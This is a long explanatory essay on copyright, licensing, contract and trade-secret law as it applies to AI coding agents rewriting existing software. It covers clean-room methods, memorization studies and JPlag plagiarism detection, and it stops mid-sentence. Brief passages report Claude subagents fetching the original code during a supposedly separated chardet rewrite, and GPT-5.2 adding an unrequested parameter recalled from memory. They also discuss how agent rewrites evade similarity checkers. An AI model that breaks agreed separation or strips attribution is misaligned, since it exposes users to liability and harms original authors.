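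Sony v. Connectix went further than Sega. Connectix sold software that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Over about six months in 1998, its engineers repeatedly copied the PlayStation's BIOS onto their machines, watched how it behaved, and disassembled parts of it when watching was not enough. The same engineers wrote Connectix's replacement, rather than a separate team that had not seen Sony's code.

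In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp*, Canby (2000) nevertheless found fair use. The trial judge had objected that Connectix used Sony's code to develop its own product rather than only studying it. Canby called this distinction artificial, because reverse engineering alternates between studying code and using it. Sony also argued that Connectix could have done the work with fewer copies. Canby answered that the reverse-engineering method has to be necessary, but each use of it does not, and that courts should not push engineers toward the least efficient solution.

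Sony v. Connectix is the best precedent for a developer whose agent consults the original during a rewrite, but it is limited because Sony never claimed that the finished product contained any of its protected code. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Connectix's engineers, who had Sony's BIOS in front of them, had carried over some of its expression. An agent that reads the original as it writes risks carrying over expression in the same way.

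### Google v. Oracle and copied interfaces

A rewrite often has to keep the original's interface, the names and formats that other programs use to call it. Google wanted programmers who knew the Java language to be able to write apps for Android phones, so it copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which gives each ready-made routine its name and its place in the library. Google's engineers wrote their own code to carry out those routines. Oracle, which had bought the company that created Java, sued.

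In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two in Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that copyright covers declaring code, and held that Google's copying was fair use. Google had taken only what programmers needed to use their existing skills, and had used it in a new setting, the smartphone. The copied lines made up 0.4% of the Java library code at issue. In dissent, Justice Thomas objected that the majority had skipped the question of whether copyright covers declaring code, and that its reasoning left such code with little real protection.

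Because the majority skipped that question, nobody can cite the decision as proof that anyone may copy an interface. The decision does help a rewrite like chardet 7, which kept the old function names so that existing programs would still run. But chardet 7 does the same job in the same setting as its predecessor, so its maintainer could not rely on the new-platform argument that helped Google. He could argue more strongly, under Altai, that compatibility dictated the names. The Google decision offers no defense for copying the code behind an interface.

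### Why a clean room is evidence and not a requirement

None of these cases requires a clean room. Altai won although the court assumed access, Connectix won without using a clean room, and Google won after deliberately copying thousands of lines. Working without a clean room doesn't prove infringement, because even an owner who shows access must still show similarity in protected expression.

A clean room is still worth having because it can end a dispute at the first half of the test, before anyone has to pay experts to analyze the two programs. Reed Smith adds that the company should keep records as the work goes on, so that it can later prove independent creation. Williams could tell the court who had worked on OSCAR 3.5 and what they had received, which was more convincing than a promise that nobody had looked at the original code.

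A clean room can also fail if the first team's specification lists the original's modules, their order and the data they exchange, because the second team can then reproduce protected structure without seeing any code. This is a particular risk when an agent writes the specification, since an agent asked to be thorough may describe how the program works as well as what it does. A separate problem is whether a model trained on the original can serve as the second team at all.

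In the chardet dispute, Pilgrim could easily show access, but he would also have to identify protected expression that survived in version 7. Blanchard's JPlag scores do not rule that out, because Altai requires courts to compare structure as well as text. His redesign therefore helps him more than the scores do. The details Blanchard says the subagents took from the old code look mostly like facts or compatibility requirements, which a court would probably exclude from the comparison.

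An agent's logs can provide direct evidence of whether it copied, which most of the older disputes lacked. A transcript of an agent opening a file and then writing a close paraphrase of it would be strong evidence of copying. A complete transcript in which the agent never opens the original would help the defendant almost as much as having one team study the original and a separate team write the new code.

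### The European rules

European law draws the same distinction but gives judges less discretion. The EU Software Directive (Directive 2009/24/EC) protects a program's expression but not the ideas and principles behind it, including those behind its interfaces. Translating or adapting a program requires the owner's permission, so an unauthorized line-by-line port can infringe in Europe too. The Directive lists what a lawful user may do without the owner's permission, and there is no general fair use defence.

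Article 5(3) lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works to find out the ideas behind it, while running it in the ways they are entitled to. They may do this to build a competing program.

Article 6 covers decompilation and is much narrower. A lawful user may decompile a program only if doing so is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others. The information needed for this must not already be readily available, and the user may decompile only the necessary parts. The user may not use what they learn for other purposes or to write a program with substantially similar expression. In Top System v. Belgium (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors in it.

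The leading case on imitation is SAS Institute v. World Programming. SAS sold software for statistical analysis, and its customers had written many scripts in the SAS language, which ran only on SAS's system. World Programming, a British company, built a system that could run the same scripts. It studied the manuals and a licensed copy of the software, but never had SAS's source code and did not decompile the program.

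The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that the Directive does not protect a program's functionality, programming language, or data file formats as expression. It reasoned that protecting them would let a company monopolize ideas. It also ruled that SAS could not use its license terms to prevent a lawful user from studying the program. But it warned that the result might have been different if World Programming had obtained the source or object code for the language or the file formats and used it to write similar elements.

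If ArtCraft's clean-room claim holds, its developer worked much as World Programming did. If an agent decompiled Photoshop to help write the replacement, the developer would have to show that each decompiled part was indispensable for compatibility, which would be difficult for most of an image editor.

World Programming did lose on its manual. After the case returned to England, the High Court found in 2013 that the manual had copied substantial parts of SAS's. Someone could make the same mistake by having an agent write a new program from scratch and then rework the old program's documentation to match.

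## Which duties survive a rewrite?

New code that copies no protected expression is not bound by the old code's copyright. If a rewrite leaves some of the old files in place, their license terms still apply. Making the finished program look different also doesn't resolve the problem if the developer accepted a contract that forbids studying the program, broke a technical lock to reach the code, or worked from stolen source.

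### Notices on the code that remains

Suppose a company has an agent replace an MIT-licensed parser, and the agent rewrites 36 of the parser's 40 files. The company must still ship the license notice with the other four. If the agent deletes the headers from every file, or copies a substantial routine into a new file without the notice, it puts the company in breach.

Apache 2.0, another common permissive license, requires more. Under Section 4, anyone who distributes the code or a derivative work must include the license, mark the files they changed, keep the existing notices in the source, and reproduce the credits from the project's NOTICE file if it has one. They may drop notices that no longer relate to any part of the work. An agent can therefore remove a credit once it has replaced the code that the credit describes, but it has to check file by file.

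Apache 2.0 also grants permission to use the contributors' patents that cover the software. A patent protects an invention however someone writes the code, and independent creation is no defence to patent infringement in the United States. A company that replaces an Apache-licensed library with new code may lose the patent permission without noticing.

Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) established that ignoring a notice term can be copyright infringement as well as a breach of contract. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from Robert Jacobsen's open source project for controlling model trains into a commercial product, and left out the authors' names and the copyright notices. The trial judge thought Jacobsen had at most a contract claim. On appeal, the Federal Circuit disagreed because the license gave permission "provided that" users met its conditions, so someone who ignored them had no permission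 to copy. The MIT and Apache licenses also phrase their notice terms as conditions.

The ruling did not make enforcement easy. When the case returned to the trial court, the court still denied Jacobsen a preliminary injunction because he had not shown enough evidence of harm. The parties settled in 2010. A court in Milan was stricter in 2023. According to Jewitt and colleagues, it held that breaching BSD-4-Clause, another permissive license, ends the license retroactively and turns commercial distribution into infringement.

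### The ban on removing copyright information

US law has a separate rule against stripping notices, Section 1202(b) of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It protects copyright management information, which includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a web address can also qualify if it clearly conveys what the statute requires.

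Under the statutory text quoted by the law firm Venable (2024), the owner has to prove two things about the defendant's state of mind. First, the defendant must have removed or altered the information intentionally, or distributed the work knowing that someone else had done so without permission. Second, the defendant must have known, or in a civil case had reasonable grounds to know, that this would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement.

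A user who tells an agent to delete the GPL headers so that customers won't recognize the code probably meets both requirements. Probably neither is met if the user only asks for shorter files and the agent deletes the headers because it treats every comment as clutter. In Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018), the Ninth Circuit ruled against photographers whose credits were lost when CoreLogic's real estate software processed their pictures, because they could not show that the company knew the loss would help anyone infringe.

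The consequences also have to involve actual infringement. In a case about Meta's use of books to train AI models, Chhabria (2025) held that people cannot intend to abet infringement by helping with a use that is fair and that they believe is fair. By the same reasoning, a developer who strips headers from a private working copy and then ships lawful new code has probably not violated Section 1202(b).

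### Doe v. GitHub

Courts have disagreed about whether a Section 1202(b) claim requires an identical copy. Several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot, a tool that suggests code, sometimes reproduced their work almost verbatim without their names or licenses. *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2024) reports that the trial judge dismissed their Section 1202(b) claim because they had not plausibly alleged identical copies. Other trial judges had read the statute differently, so the question went to the Ninth Circuit before the rest of the case was over.

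The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, argued against an identical-copy rule, objecting that GitHub was defending the mass removal of notices merely because the copies were not exact. Bersh (2026), in a student note in the Stanford Law Review, wanted the rule for language models, with liability limited to exact matches with training data, where the removal is clear and a developer could have avoided it.

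On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for GitHub, but it based its reasoning on the meaning of the word "remove". Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote that Copilot creates new works that never contained notices, rather than taking notices off a copy of an existing work. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), written by a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting GitHub, adds that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, so an inexact copy is not automatically safe.

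The ruling leaves part of the dispute open. The court refused to consider the programmers' other theory, which concerned the model's input rather than its output, because they had forfeited it. Two breach-of-contract claims remain in the trial court. The programmers have until mid-December to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, or longer if they obtained an extension or sought a rehearing.

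A coding agent is often in a weaker legal position than Copilot was, because it may have the original file open. Copilot, as the complaint described it, produced code from statistical patterns learned in training. If an agent copies the file, deletes the header and then edits the code, it has removed a notice from an existing copy, and the later edits don't undo that. If it reads the file and writes a new one from scratch, the user can argue that the new file never had a notice to remove. An identical-copy rule would work badly here, because an agent could evade it by renaming one variable.

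### How duties disappear without a plan

Developers often lose track of license terms without trying to evade them. Jewitt and colleagues offer the most evidence, although it concerns AI components rather than rewritten programs. Their 232,270 chains run from datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, to applications on GitHub.

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one component had no declared license. Without a license, the owner keeps all rights, yet 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite license. Of the chains where every component had a known license, 37.5% dropped at least one type of license. Copyleft terms were mostly lost between the dataset and the model. Licenses written for AI models, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, were mostly lost between the model and the application. For example, of the 321 applications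 that had a known license and used StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 did not keep StarCoder's license.

A developer who reads only a model's license label can miss licensing problems in its training data. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications in the study use, is labeled with the permissive Apache 2.0 license. But of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no license and three require derivatives to keep the same terms.

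The study did not measure intent, but its chains end in 24,076 applications, and that many developers are more likely to be acting out of habit than following a scheme. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that some may not realize that upstream terms apply to them, or may assume that their own license overrides those terms. Some upstream terms may never have applied, because a model trained on a dataset is not necessarily a derivative work of it. Training data is declared for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, so the results for the rest of the site could be better or worse.

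Permissive license labels have a high survival rate, but the notice, which is the main thing these licenses require, is often missing. An earlier audit by the same group found that over 96% of permissively labeled datasets and models lacked the required full license text.

An agent that assembles a project from existing packages can easily repeat these mistakes by trusting the top-level label. The user might avoid liability under Section 1202(b) for lack of knowledge, but would still have broken the license condition.

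### Contracts that forbid reverse engineering

A contract can prohibit uses that copyright law allows. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for design software, with license terms in the package that prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, bought copies and soon released a product with similar features. In Bowers v. Baystate (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld the contract claim, for which the jury had awarded about $3.8 million. It held that federal copyright law does not override an agreement not to reverse engineer a product, even where the reverse engineering would otherwise be fair use.

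Judge Dyk dissented on this point, arguing that a seller should not be able to abolish fair use by printing a few non-negotiable words on a package. His objection is strong, since a clause that comes in every box works more like a law than a bargain. An earlier decision, Vault v. Quaid (1988), had refused to enforce a similar ban that relied on a Louisiana statute. But Davidson v. Jung (2005) followed Bowers. Volunteers in that case had studied the network traffic of Blizzard's games to build a free alternative to its online service. The Eighth Circuit held that they had given up any right to do so by clicking to accept the license.

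In Europe, the same clause may be void if it stops a lawful user from observing how a program works, as SAS learned.

An agent would put its user in breach if it did something the contract forbids, for example decompiling the product or systematically testing it to copy its behaviour, even if the new code were entirely original. In the trial-agreement example, the customer promised not to copy the product at all, so even a perfect clean-room rewrite might not help. A competitor who never accepted those terms could freely build the same program.

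The agent often cannot see the contract unless someone puts it in the workspace, so it may have to ask about it. It can also create a contract by accident. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An agent that clicks "I agree" while installing a trial version may bind its user to a ban on reverse engineering.

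### Technical locks

Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. An agent might do this by decrypting a protected program file or disabling a license check to inspect the code. Reading an unprotected file doesn't break such a measure, even if the license forbids reading it.

Courts disagree about whether someone can violate the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks without infringing copyright. The Ninth Circuit held in MDY v. Blizzard (2010) that they can, while the Federal Circuit has required some connection to infringement. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, writing non-infringing code afterwards would not excuse breaking the lock.

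Section 1201(f) makes an exception for interoperability, meaning that programs can exchange information and use it. A person who lawfully has the right to use a program may break its lock if all of these are true:

- The sole purpose is to identify what an independently created program needs in order to work with other programs.
- That information was not already readily available.
- The work does not itself infringe copyright.

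The volunteers in Davidson v. Jung relied on this exception and lost. Blizzard's games used a secret exchange with its server to check that each copy was genuine. The volunteers' server imitated the exchange but also let people play pirated copies, and the court held that this took the project outside the exception. An agent that writes a converter for a locked file format has a better case than one that unlocks a whole application to write a substitute, because the substitute may not need to work with other software.

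### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can protect ideas and methods that copyright does not. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. If Maya, who wrote the bicycle rental program, kept her pricing formula confidential, a court would ignore the formula when comparing the programs for copyright infringement. But if a former employee gave the formula to a competitor's agent, the competitor could still be liable, even if the agent wrote completely different code around it.

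Federal law allows people to learn a trade secret through reverse engineering or independent discovery, but not through theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence. Someone who uses a secret received from another person can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was obtained by one of those improper methods. The appeals court revived the trade secret claim against Altai partly because the company might have had reason to know that Arney was using his former employer's secrets.

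For an agent, the warning signs are usually in the workspace. A file may have another company's name and "confidential" at the top, or the user may say that a friend who works there sent it. Translating the file into another language, or summarizing its algorithm for a second agent, would still use the secret. A clean room can't fix this, because the specification would contain the secret.

Leaked information may stop being secret once enough people have seen it, as a California appeals court found in 2004 about a DVD decryption program that had spread across the internet. The owner of leaked source code, such as Anthropic, might then have a weak trade secret claim against someone who downloaded it late, but it would still own the copyright.

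### Who is liable when an agent does the work

An agent is not a legal person, so the owner has to sue somebody else. That would usually be the user, or the company that employs them. Whether ignorance helps depends on the duty:

| Duty | Who breaks it | What that person must have known |
|---|---|---|
| License condition on notices | Whoever copies or distributes the code without permission | Nothing |
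| Ban on removing copyright information | Whoever removes it, or distributes the code afterwards | That the information was missing without permission, and that this would help or hide infringement |
| Contract | Whoever accepted the terms | Nothing |
| Technical lock | Whoever breaks it | Nothing, though a court may reduce damages for an innocent mistake |
| Trade secret | Whoever wrongly acquires, uses or discloses it | That it came from a theft or breach of confidence, or facts that should have warned them |

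A user can infringe copyright even if they never looked at the code an agent wrote. Altai paid damages over the first version of OSCAR even though nobody else at the company knew Arney had copied code. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the usual range of statutory damages as $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

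It is less clear whether the company providing the agent also copies the work. Music publishers have sued Anthropic over song lyrics in Claude's training data and answers. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), Anthropic argues that users, not the company, supply the deliberate act behind any lyrics Claude produces. The court had not decided the point when PayAuthors reported the argument.

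A ruling on computer hacking law gives that argument some support. Amazon had tried to stop Perplexity's agent from using its website on behalf of customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to have "accessed" Amazon's computers. But the ruling was preliminary and concerned a different law, so a court could still decide that a company whose model chooses every line of a program plays a larger part in copying than one whose agent opens a web page.

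If only the user infringes directly, the owner can try to hold the provider responsible for helping. Cox v. Sony, decided on 25 March 2026, makes this much harder. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. Writing for seven of the nine justices, Justice Thomas held that contributory infringement requires intent, not just knowledge that some customers will infringe. An owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

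Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. Her approach would leave more room for a claim against a provider that knowingly helps with a specific infringing rewrite. Under the majority's rule, the provider of a general-purpose coding agent is probably safe, because the agent has many lawful uses. A service that advertises an escape from copyleft is at greater risk, because the Court earlier held the file-sharing company Grokster liable for encouraging infringement, including by marketing its software to Napster users. The copyright owner would still have to prove that the service's rewrites infringe.

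The Cox ruling did not change vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the person doing it. An earlier appeals ruling had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because the company charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online. Coding agent providers often charge by use and can block requests, so the claim against them is somewhat stronger. But a provider that charges the same rate for lawful and infringing rewrites can argue that it does not profit directly from the infringement.

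## Can a model that has read the original write a clean version?

A clean room depends on programmers who never saw the original code, and few coding agents qualify if that code is open source. In *AI Could Be Your Next Team for Clean Room Development*, the technology licensing lawyer Heather Meeker writes that a coding model has probably been exposed to almost all the open source code ever written. A company that replaces the team writing the new version with an agent may therefore be using a model trained on the original.

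### Three kinds of exposure

The original can reach a rewrite through the model's training data, through the agent's workspace, or through the person giving the instructions.

If a model saw the original code during training, nobody working on the rewrite can undo that. Users usually can't confirm whether it did, because AI companies seldom publish their training data. They can safely assume that a model has seen a popular open source library, but that assumption is much weaker for a commercial program whose source has never been public.

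Workspace exposure occurs when the agent opens the original during the task. Moumoula and colleagues point out that the same loop that writes the new code can read the old code if it is public, in the workspace, or named in the prompt. An agent can end its separation from the original with one web request, as Claude's subagents did during the chardet rewrite. Workspace exposure is the easiest kind to prevent, by removing the files and the network connection, and the easiest to check later from the logs.

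Operator exposure is the human's own knowledge of the original. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker accepts that Blanchard could not unlearn what he knew from being the maintainer. Someone in his position can pass on the old design without opening a file, by dictating the architecture or rejecting drafts until they resemble the original. Blanchard said that he wrote none of the code by hand but reviewed, tested and iterated on every piece. *AI can rewrite open source code* (2026) suggests that this much involvement could weaken the claim that version 7 is an entirely new project.

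Using an empty repository addresses only workspace exposure, and using an operator who has never seen the project only operator exposure, so neither changes what the model learned in training.

### The two-agent clean room

Suppose that a competitor wants to replace Maya's bicycle rental program and uses one agent for each team. The process would go roughly like this:

1. One agent reads Maya's code and writes a specification of what the program does, including its inputs, its outputs and the fee for each length of delay.
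2. A person checks the specification and removes anything about how Maya organized her code.
3. Another agent, in a separate environment without Maya's code or internet access, writes a new program from the specification.
4. That agent tests the program against the specification and fixes its own bugs.

Meeker describes a debugging rule for human clean-room teams that agents could easily break. When a test fails, the specification team may confirm whether the specification is accurate but may not suggest a fix, because the suggestion might copy the original. Agents in a team normally share whatever helps, so a supervising agent that can read both workspaces could pass Maya's code from one to the other while trying to be useful. Two agents that run on the same model also share its training, however carefully the operator separates their files.

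Expression can leak through the process in several places:

| What crosses over | Example | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The specification lists Maya's private helper functions | Compatibility may require the names that other programs call, but it doesn't require internal ones |
| Tests | The competitor reuses Maya's tests, which check each of her nine routines | The new program has to copy her division into nine routines, and she may own the tests too |
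| Data tables | The specification includes Maya's list of fee-free days | Facts are free to use, but a creative selection or arrangement may not be |
| Detailed pseudocode | The specification describes how each routine updates the running score | The new program may become a paraphrase of the old one |
| Memorized passages | The second agent recalls one of Maya's routines from training | Checking the specification won't catch it |

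OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that reveals internal design. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public Python projects. The tests for one task import a helper function, get_annotation, that isn't mentioned in the task description, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails. If a clean-room team reused such a test, its second agent would have to copy that part of the original's structure. OpenAI found tests that enforced specific implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited. It chose tasks that a model often failed, so the share is probably lower among ordinary tests.

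A team can close several of these leaks by never reading the source. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Wine, a project that lets Windows programs run on other operating systems. Wine forbids contributors to disassemble Microsoft's code. If they are unsure how a Windows function behaves, they write a small test program and run it on Windows. ArtCraft's PhotoCraft uses hundreds of real Photoshop files in a similar way, and after about two weeks it matched Photoshop's rendering on 146 of 170 test files.

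Someone who studies a program from the outside isn't free to copy everything they see. PhotoCraft deliberately reproduces Photoshop's menus, shortcuts and panel layout. Mandel and colleagues warn that this could be infringement even if every line of PhotoCraft's code was written independently.

### How often models reproduce their training code

It is hard to tell whether a model remembered a function or simply wrote it well, since two competent programmers often produce the same short routine. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, addressed this by comparing versions of the same model from before and after a late stage of training. They gave both versions the opening line of a function from that stage's training data, and a little of the code before it, and had them write the rest. If only the later version reproduced the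 function, they counted it as memorized. They used functions of 10 to 50 lines that contained meaningful logic, up to 5,000 from each dataset.

Across four openly available models, the extra training caused the models to reproduce 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. They reproduced 0.3% to 3.4% as differently written code that behaved the same way in at least 80% of test runs. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of the model reproduced that logic in a completely restructured function, while the earlier version wrote something unrelated.

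The near-verbatim copies matter most for copyright. Code with the same behaviour and a new structure is close to what the law allows, although it could still contain a creative choice from the original. Such code is more worrying for a company whose confidential pricing logic has ended up in a model's training data.

As an illustration, if the near-verbatim rates held for a library of 500 functions, roughly two to five would be close copies. An agent working from a specification isn't prompted with the original's preceding lines, which should lower the rate. Large commercial models may have memorised more, since in this study a model with 32 billion parameters reproduced behaviour 20% to 70% more often than its 7-billion version. Meeus and colleagues also acknowledge that the later versions were trained on other new code, so some apparent memorisation may just reflect better programming ability.

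Repetition in the training data makes recall more likely. The Python functions whose behaviour the larger model reproduced in new wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14 for ordinary functions, so a widely copied library is at greater risk of being reproduced. But if dozens of people have written much the same function, there may be little in it that any of them can own.

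OpenAI found memorization in commercial models too. It had GPT-5 question three models about the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, trying different approaches over 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from one project's code. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the exact change and its line numbers. But GPT-5 had the answers and was trying to get the models to reproduce them, and programmers discuss these tasks unusually widely. The results show that the models could recall code, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

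A more worrying example for a clean room arose while GPT-5.2 was simply solving a task from Django, a web framework. In its written reasoning, it recalled that a later version of Django had a parameter called edit_only, and it decided to add the parameter even though the task had not explicitly requested it. An agent in a clean room could do the same without intending to copy anything, by using what it remembered of the original to guess what the user wanted.

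The wording of the specification may affect the risk. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT reproduced more copyleft code when it had more context. A fuller specification helps the second agent match the original's behaviour, but it may also make the agent more likely to reproduce memorised code. Leaving out the original project's name is an easy precaution, given how little prompting Gemini needed.

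*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that models also memorize documentation, data structures, unique snippets and license text, the last probably because so many repositories contain the same licenses. A supposedly clean file could therefore include a license header that nobody gave the agent.

### Does training on the original defeat a clean room?

Meeker thinks AI can make clean rooms practical for companies that can't staff two teams. She argues that a model trained on enough material should not reproduce any single source. She also points out that human clean rooms for open source software were never perfectly clean, because nobody can prove that a programmer has never seen public code. Lawyers usually settle for an environment with no local copy of the original. In her article on chardet, she describes the AI as a "neutral actor" between the person who writes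 the specification and the new code.

Her recommendations are more cautious than that phrase suggests. When the original is open source, she is most interested in using AI to write the specification. She sees more promise in using AI as the programmer when the original is proprietary, because models mostly haven't trained on proprietary code. Her argument is therefore weakest when an agent writes the replacement for a public library, which is the kind of rewrite that angers open source authors most.

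Critics say a model trained on the original can't write a clean version. Zoë Kooyman, who runs the Free Software Foundation, told The Register that there is nothing "clean" about a model that has ingested the code it is rewriting. Mandel and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that new code written from a specification need not copy anything, but warn that if the original was in the training data, the model could still copy expression from it.

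Kooyman is right that such a process isn't a clean room in the traditional sense. But access alone doesn't make the result a derivative work, which is why Altai could win. If exposure alone were enough, nearly everything a coding model writes would be a derivative work of nearly everything in its training data.

But good faith doesn't excuse copying from memory. In 1976 a New York court held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", even though it accepted that he had copied the tune subconsciously. A developer whose agent reproduces a protected routine from memory could lose a lawsuit for the same reason, even if complete logs showed that the agent never opened the original.

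Another argument is that the model itself contains a copy of the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models, and notes that legal scholars have discussed whether a memorized work inside a model counts as a "copy" under US law. If it does, that would mainly be a problem for the company that trained the model, not for a user whose new code copies no protected expression.

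No court is known to have decided whether a model trained on a program can write a clean replacement for it. Reed Smith lists the question as open, and Mandel and colleagues still considered it unclear in October 2026. Other AI copyright disputes are reaching the courts, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new lawsuits in that month.

### Who owns the new code?

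Even if a model's rewrite infringes nothing, its user may not hold a copyright in it. In the United States, only a human can be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system listed as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Thaler v. Perlmutter, which left the appeals court's decision in place. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) explains that the justices can still take up the question in a future case.

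Thaler claimed no human contribution, but a person who directs a coding agent does contribute something. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control over the output to count as its authors. People can own whatever expression they contributed that remains visible in the output, as well as their creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI material. The Office decides case by case, so no set number of edits makes a program someone's property.

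Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's view of prompts in a federal court in Colorado. He made a prize-winning picture with the image generator Midjourney, and the law firm McBrayer reports that the Office refused to register it three times, although he had used at least 600 prompts. The case, Allen v. Perlmutter, was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A win for Allen would help developers who steer an agent through hundreds of instructions.

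Other countries may reach different answers, so the same file could be protected by copyright in one country and free to use in another. Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reports that India's copyright office also refused to accept an AI system as an author but considers AI-generated work eligible for protection.

If nobody holds copyright in the code, there are no rights for a copyright license to cover. Anyone could delete an MIT notice from a file that an agent wrote entirely by itself, and a project could not use the GPL to keep such a file open. A company that had an agent rewrite a copyleft library for a closed product would have to protect the replacement through secrecy and contracts.

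The clean-room argument makes the ownership problem worse. To show that the new code copies nothing, the developer says that the specification contained only ideas. But if the specification was the developer's only contribution, the developer contributed only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. A developer who rewrites and rearranges the agent's output has a stronger claim to own the result, but one who knows the original well also has more chances to reintroduce its expression.

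Uncertainty about who owns the new code doesn't weaken the original author's rights, which is why Meeker calls the ownership question a red herring in the chardet dispute. If part of version 7 copied Pilgrim's protected expression, he could enforce his copyright in that part whether or not Blanchard owned anything else in the file.

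## Can a laundered codebase be recognized afterwards?

Standard tools can usually match a laundered codebase to the original if the agent reworked it line by line, but if the agent reorganized the whole program, they can rarely tell the result from code that somebody wrote independently. An author who suspects a laundered copy may have little other evidence, because whoever ran the agent usually has the logs.

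### How JPlag compares two programs

JPlag, the checker Blanchard ran on chardet, began as a tool for catching students who copy programming exercises. *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) explains that JPlag first turns each program into a string of tokens, which are labels for the kinds of statement it contains. For example, the start of a loop becomes "Begin While" and a line that adds one to a counter becomes "Assign". JPlag ignores comments, spacing and variable names, so a student who renames every variable gets the same tokens.

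JPlag then finds the longest run of tokens that both programs share, marks it as matched, and looks for the next longest. It stops when no shared run reaches a minimum length, which keeps short coincidences out of the score. The score is the share of all the tokens that the matched runs cover:

similarity = 2 × matched tokens ÷ (tokens in program A + tokens in program B)

Suppose Maya's bicycle rental program has 400 tokens, a suspected copy has 600, and the matched runs cover 150 tokens in each. The similarity is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. Current versions also report a maximum, which is the matched share of the smaller program, in this case 150 ÷ 400, or 37.5%.

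The average and the maximum can be far apart. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, reports an average of only 3.3% between versions 5.2 and 6.0 of chardet, although he regards version 6.0 as a derivative of the older code. He had added a great deal of supporting code, which diluted the average, but the maximum was still 80%. Anyone who is shown an average should ask for the maximum as well. (Both were low for version 7.)

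A low score means the two programs share few long runs of tokens, but it doesn't show how the writer arrived at the new structure. If a programmer studied Maya's code for a week and then reorganized it, the result could score as low as a program by someone who had never seen hers. Researchers use the term "Type 4 clones" for pieces of code that do the same job with a different structure, and Moumoula and colleagues point out that JPlag was never designed to find them.

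This gap mattered less when people had to do the rewriting. In its original tests, JPlag reliably caught more than 90% of the 77 plagiarized programs. Volunteers trying to fool it produced many of those programs, and most spent between 7 and 40 minutes on each. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) explains that a detector is effective only while fooling it takes more effort than doing the assignment, and that automated tools have removed that protection.

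Sağlam and Schmid tested two improvements to JPlag on more than four million comparisons of student programs. The improvements widened the gap between copies and honest work by up to 99.65 percentage points when the copies were disguised mechanically, by inserting useless statements, but by at most 19 points when the disguises were AI-generated. Better token matching therefore helps, but least against the kind of rewriting that agents do.

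### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

Moumoula and colleagues had agents rewrite six popular copyleft Python projects with the original in the workspace throughout, and used JPlag to measure how similar the rewrites were to the originals. If rewrites made this way score low, a low score can't show that the writer worked without the original.

In 15 of the 69 runs, five agents each rewrote Deep-Live-Cam, the face-swapping program, under three prompts:

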